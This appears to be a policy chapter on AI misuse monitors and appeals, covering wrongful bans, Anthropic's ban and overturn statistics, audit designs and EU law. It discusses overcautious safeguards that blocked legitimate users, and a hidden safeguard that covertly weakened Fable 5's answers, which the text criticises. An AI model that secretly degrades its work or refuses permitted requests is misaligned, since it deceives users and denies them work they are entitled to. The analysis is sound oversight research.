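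When a check triggers, the team should first look for a recent product change, the most likely cause of a sudden jump. If the flags contain more abuse of familiar kinds, the base-rate correction is enough. If they contain more innocent requests, the team should train the classifier on examples of the new traffic. If they contain a new attack, the team should retrain the classifier and use a temporary rule in the meantime. After any of these changes, the team can run the old version silently for another month to measure how much of the difference in the flag rate came from the change.

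Each temporary rule should have a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date, perhaps 30 days away. On that date the rule stops blocking, but for another two weeks it records what it would have blocked. If the rule targets spam and reviewers find no abuse in 300 of those requests, the company can delete it. For an attack where the threshold is 1 in 4,001, 300 clean requests are far too few. That rule should keep blocking until the main classifier reliably catches the attack, and its owner should have to renew it every 30 days.

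## Telling users and hearing their appeals

Appeals let a company reverse mistaken blocks and bans. They also reveal false positives that its own audits might have missed, and a cluster of similar appeals can point to a faulty rule. To find such a cluster, someone has to count and compare the appeals, because a team that handles them one at a time can restore forty accounts without noticing that the same rule led to every suspension.

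### From notice to remedy

Users can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Anthropic's revised system card for Fable 5 says that its apps tell users which model answered a flagged request. By default, developers on the API get a refusal with a reason and a category. Bans can be less visible. Haruhi968 (2026), a paying ChatGPT user, reported in *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident* that they got no warning email and discovered the ban from a login error.

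The user also needs a reason specific enough to act on. Suppose a monitor sends every new conversation to a weaker model because of a stored note about a virus. The user can delete the note if the message names it, but a message that gives only "biology" as the reason doesn't help much. An attacker would learn something from the more specific message too, so the company might name the note but withhold the score and the exact passage.

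Banned users also need an appeal channel they can still reach. Anthropic's appeal form works only for users who are logged in to the banned account. Banned users can also export their data, with limits that depend on the violation. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused can request a review from the login screen. Anthropic offers less for a single flagged request. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a post from the company's developer account, ClaudeDevs, lists a feedback command, a thumbs-down button and a form for API customers. Anthropic learns about its errors this way, but the post doesn't promise users a reply.

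The reviewer should be a person who took no part in the original decision, since the model that flagged the account would probably repeat its mistake. A user, Haruhi968, reported that OpenAI rejected a second appeal within seconds. The first rejection had ruled out further requests, so software may have closed the second one automatically, but the user had no way to tell whether a person had read the case.

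On its appeals page, Anthropic gives no deadline for replies and warns that they are slower than usual. It received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. At 12 minutes each, they would occupy 55 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week. A company that can't keep up could start with appeals from accounts that scored just above the threshold, since those bans are the most likely to be wrong.

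When a company reverses a mistaken ban, it should do more than restore access. If a user lost a paid account for ten days, the company should credit or refund ten days' subscription. It should also delete the mistaken flag so that it doesn't count towards a later ban, then look for other users affected by the same fault.

### When one fault hits many accounts

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended an unknown number of accounts. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the company's status updates. OpenAI acknowledged the wrongful suspensions about two hours after it began investigating. Within another hour it reported that services had recovered, but that evening it was still finding more affected users. It finished the next morning, after restoring accounts and emailing people about their subscriptions. The updates don't give the cause.

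OpenAI was right not to wait for each user to appeal. But some users who did appeal ended up worse off, according to *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum (Madbaron, 2026). Madbaron appealed at once and received a final rejection, which support said it couldn't reopen, while people who waited reportedly got their accounts back. A staff member later wrote that OpenAI had banned Madbaron's account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had reviewed it by hand, so the ban may have been unrelated to the fault.

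The policy is a problem even if OpenAI was right about Madbaron. A reviewer who upholds a ban in the morning can't know that the company will find a fault in its detection system that afternoon. When a company finds such a fault, it should reopen every decision that relied on the faulty evidence, including those it called final.

In *Account Suspension Appeal*, another user, Kanon0917, reported being banned on the same day and emailing for several days without a reply. A staff member took up the case after the user posted about it publicly. These reports come from the users themselves and can't show how often appeals fail.

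Google admitted a wrongful suspension in November 2026. A developer named Noah was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding app, when Google disabled his whole account. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google called this "a mistake on our part" and blamed the systems it uses to detect hijacked accounts. Google said the ban had nothing to do with AI use, so this wasn't a misuse monitor's false positive, but Noah faced the same problem as a user wrongly flagged by one.

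Google restored the account within a day. By then millions of people had seen Noah's post, and a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised a fix. Sharma points out that most people have only the appeal form. Public complaints are a poor substitute for appeals because they favour users with large followings, who don't necessarily have the strongest cases.

The same episode shows how the scope of a penalty affects how much harm a false positive does. Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained that Google froze his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken, and that this stopped his advertising and YouTube income. Google says that people who break the rules of Gemini or Antigravity normally lose only that service, after a warning. With that limit, a user flagged by mistake keeps their email. Google also plans to let more people recover accounts by text message and, according to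 IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026), to reduce false positives.

### What Anthropic's counts show

Anthropic (2026) publishes half-yearly counts of bans, appeals and overturns (bans reversed on appeal) on its Transparency Hub. The last three columns are calculated from the rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturns as a share of appeals | Overturns as a share of bans |
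|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the latest period, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, but the number of bans overturned rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned a larger share of people wrongly, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. It may also have banned a new group of users who were easily shown to be innocent.

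The stated grounds for bans have changed too. In February and August 2025, Anthropic's hub listed only breaches of the usage policy. By January 2026, it also listed breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. This makes the early and late periods harder to compare, but the wording alone doesn't explain the later jump in the overturn rate, which was still only 3.3% in the first period with the broader wording.

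The 10.6% may also understate the overturn rate among appeals Anthropic has decided. For example, if 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still pending at the end of June, the rate among the rest was 14%.

Neither 10.6% nor 0.37% is the false-positive rate, which can't be calculated because Anthropic doesn't publish how many accounts are legitimate or how many of those it banned. The counts also don't show what share of bans were wrong. A spammer with a thousand accounts will usually open new ones rather than appeal, so banning spammers raises the number of bans much more than the number of appeals. Many wrongly banned users also never appeal, especially if they had a free account or expect nobody to read their appeal.

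The number of wrongful bans depends on two unknowns. Write *a* for the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and *s* for the share of those appeals that succeed. If every overturn corrects a real mistake, then

wrongful bans = overturns / (*a* × *s*)

The table applies this to the 42,000 overturns, with invented values for *a* and *s*.

| Wronged users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
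|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 93,000 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 70% | 200,000 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |

All three rows fit Anthropic's published counts. A company could also lower its overturn rate by making appeals harder to win, without making its bans more accurate.

Overturn rates on other services vary for similar reasons. YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report covered about 722 million automated copyright claims from the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won about 60% of the disputes. A copyright owner who doesn't respond in time loses, so uploaders won some of those disputes by default. The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Users who take a case to an outside body have usually lost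 an internal appeal or feel strongly that they are right, so that figure can't be applied to everyone whose post a platform removed.

### A random audit of bans

To find out how many bans are wrong, a company has to review bans whether or not anyone appealed. It could draw 2,000 bans at random from a six-month period and mix in 500 accounts it never banned, so that reviewers can't assume every account is guilty. Two people would judge each case separately, without seeing the monitor's score or the result of any appeal. At 12 minutes each, the 5,000 reviews would take a team of 50 two and a half days.

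Suppose they find that 35 of the 2,000 bans were wrong. The error rate is then 1.75%, with a 95% range of about 1.3% to 2.4%. Across 11.4 million bans, that is roughly 140,000 to 280,000 wrongly banned users. The company can also roughly estimate *a* by checking how many of the 35 appealed.

A simple random sample would consist mostly of the most common type of ban, probably spam. If only 1% of bans concerned cybersecurity, the sample would contain about 20 of them, too few to show whether the monitor often flags security researchers by mistake. The company should therefore take a separate sample for each ban reason, then weight the results to get an overall rate.

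Reviewers can still make mistakes, because a conversation may not show whether a penetration tester had the client's permission. The company could invite some of the banned users in the sample to explain themselves, even if they never appealed. Some would lie and many wouldn't reply, but a contract or an employer's letter could settle cases that the conversation alone can't.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

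An audit of bans would miss mistakes by a safeguard that changes answers without blocking anyone. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard like this for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card as saying these measures "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. The methods, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, included modifying the prompt and steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

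Researchers objected within hours. Their central complaint, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, was that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. The critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as its opponents. Critics also worried about the effect on academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. For example, a researcher testing models could publish a low score without knowing that a safeguard had caused it.

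Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Flagged requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model or, on the API, return a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

In the ClaudeDevs post, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because attackers can probe a visible one, so a visible safeguard needs a wider margin around the prohibited requests. If attackers can't tell when they have triggered a safeguard, it can target those requests more narrowly and block fewer harmless ones. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives until its classifiers improved.

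The cost rule can be used to weigh this argument. Anthropic's estimate for the hidden safeguard was 0.03% of traffic, which would be 30,000 exchanges a day on the invented service. Suppose half of those are false positives, and that a visible safeguard has to flag 60,000 exchanges to catch the same 15,000 real cases. False positives would then rise from 15,000 to 45,000, so the hidden version is better for legitimate users only if each hidden mistake harms them less than three times as much as a visible one. That seems unlikely, because a user who sees a fallback can ask another model within minutes, while an engineer who trusts a deliberately weakened answer may spend days looking for the fault in their own code.

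Hidden mistakes also last longer, because affected users can't report them and the company doesn't get the complaints that would help it narrow the safeguard. Anthropic said the hidden version had very few false positives, but the people best placed to dispute that didn't know they had been flagged. Secrecy works worst against the strongest opponents. A rival laboratory can run the same task on several models and notice that one is oddly weak, which a student with one subscription probably can't do.

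A company could wait a week before telling users that a request was flagged. The delay would slow an attacker who revises a request after each result, and legitimate users could still appeal. It wouldn't stop an attacker who sends a hundred versions on the same day and waits for the results, and a user who had relied on a weakened answer would learn about the flag too late.

The US ban on telling bank customers about suspicious activity reports imposes similar secrecy, because a launderer who knew about a report could move the money or destroy records. But the customer's payment usually still goes through, and if prosecutors bring charges, the accused can answer them in court. The hidden Fable 5 safeguard immediately reduced the quality of the user's work, with no investigation to protect and no outside body to check the decision. The bank rule is a better model for police referrals, where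 a warning could prompt a dangerous user to act sooner. Even there, secrecy does harm when it spreads to other decisions, such as when a bank closes an account without saying why.

### Legal rights to contest a decision

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some users a right to most of the steps in an appeal. Under Article 17, a hosting service (one that stores material for its users) must give a specific reason when it restricts content or an account for breaking the law or its terms. It must also say whether it used automated means and how the user can contest the decision. It doesn't owe this explanation to people who post deceptive commercial material in bulk, which includes most spammers.

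Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' material to the public. Platforms must let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision, and they can't use software alone to decide those complaints. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to issue a non-binding ruling. Small companies are mostly exempt from both articles.

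These rules fit chatbots badly. A private conversation with a model doesn't spread anything to the public, so a company can argue that Articles 20 and 21 don't cover a ban for what someone typed in one. Features that let users publish their chats are easier to classify as a platform. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the Act, and notes that the official reporting templates don't always suit such a service.

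On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, as reported in its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) explains that the new duties for ChatGPT's search function are risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, data access and transparency reports. They don't include complaint handling, because Articles 20 and 21 of the Act cover platforms and not search engines. The designation could still help users indirectly. The risk assessments must consider effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, so an auditor could ask how often the search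 function wrongly refuses people.

EU data protection law may give banned users further rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such a decision if a contract with the user requires it, but the user can then demand human review, give their side and contest the result. Losing an account needed for work could well be significant enough, but having one question blocked probably isn't.

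A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a human nominally approves it. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled in favour of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a misuse monitor's score might count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it.

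The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people subject to such decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation. This could affect an AI company that refuses to explain a ban for fear of helping attackers, although neither ruling concerned a misuse monitor.

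### Do explanations keep customers?

A company might be more willing to explain its decisions if doing so helped it keep customers, but the evidence for this is indirect. The two studies of bank fraud victims disagree on whether naming the culprit helps the bank keep them as customers. Learning who committed the fraud is also better news for a customer than learning why an AI company suspected them.

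Content moderation is a closer comparison. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied 32 million posts on the discussion site Reddit. Users who got an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from software worked about as well as those from human moderators. This suggests that automatic explanations can help people follow the rules. But moderators chose when to explain, so the users who got explanations may have differed from the rest, and a lower removal rate doesn't show that users were more likely to stay.

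An AI company could test this by giving one random group of blocked users a specific reason and another group a generic message, then comparing cancellations after six months. If 5% of users normally cancel and a specific reason would lower that to 4%, the company would need about 6,700 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also compare how many users in each group later get prohibited requests past the monitor, since a reason that helps a biologist rephrase a question could help an attacker do the same.
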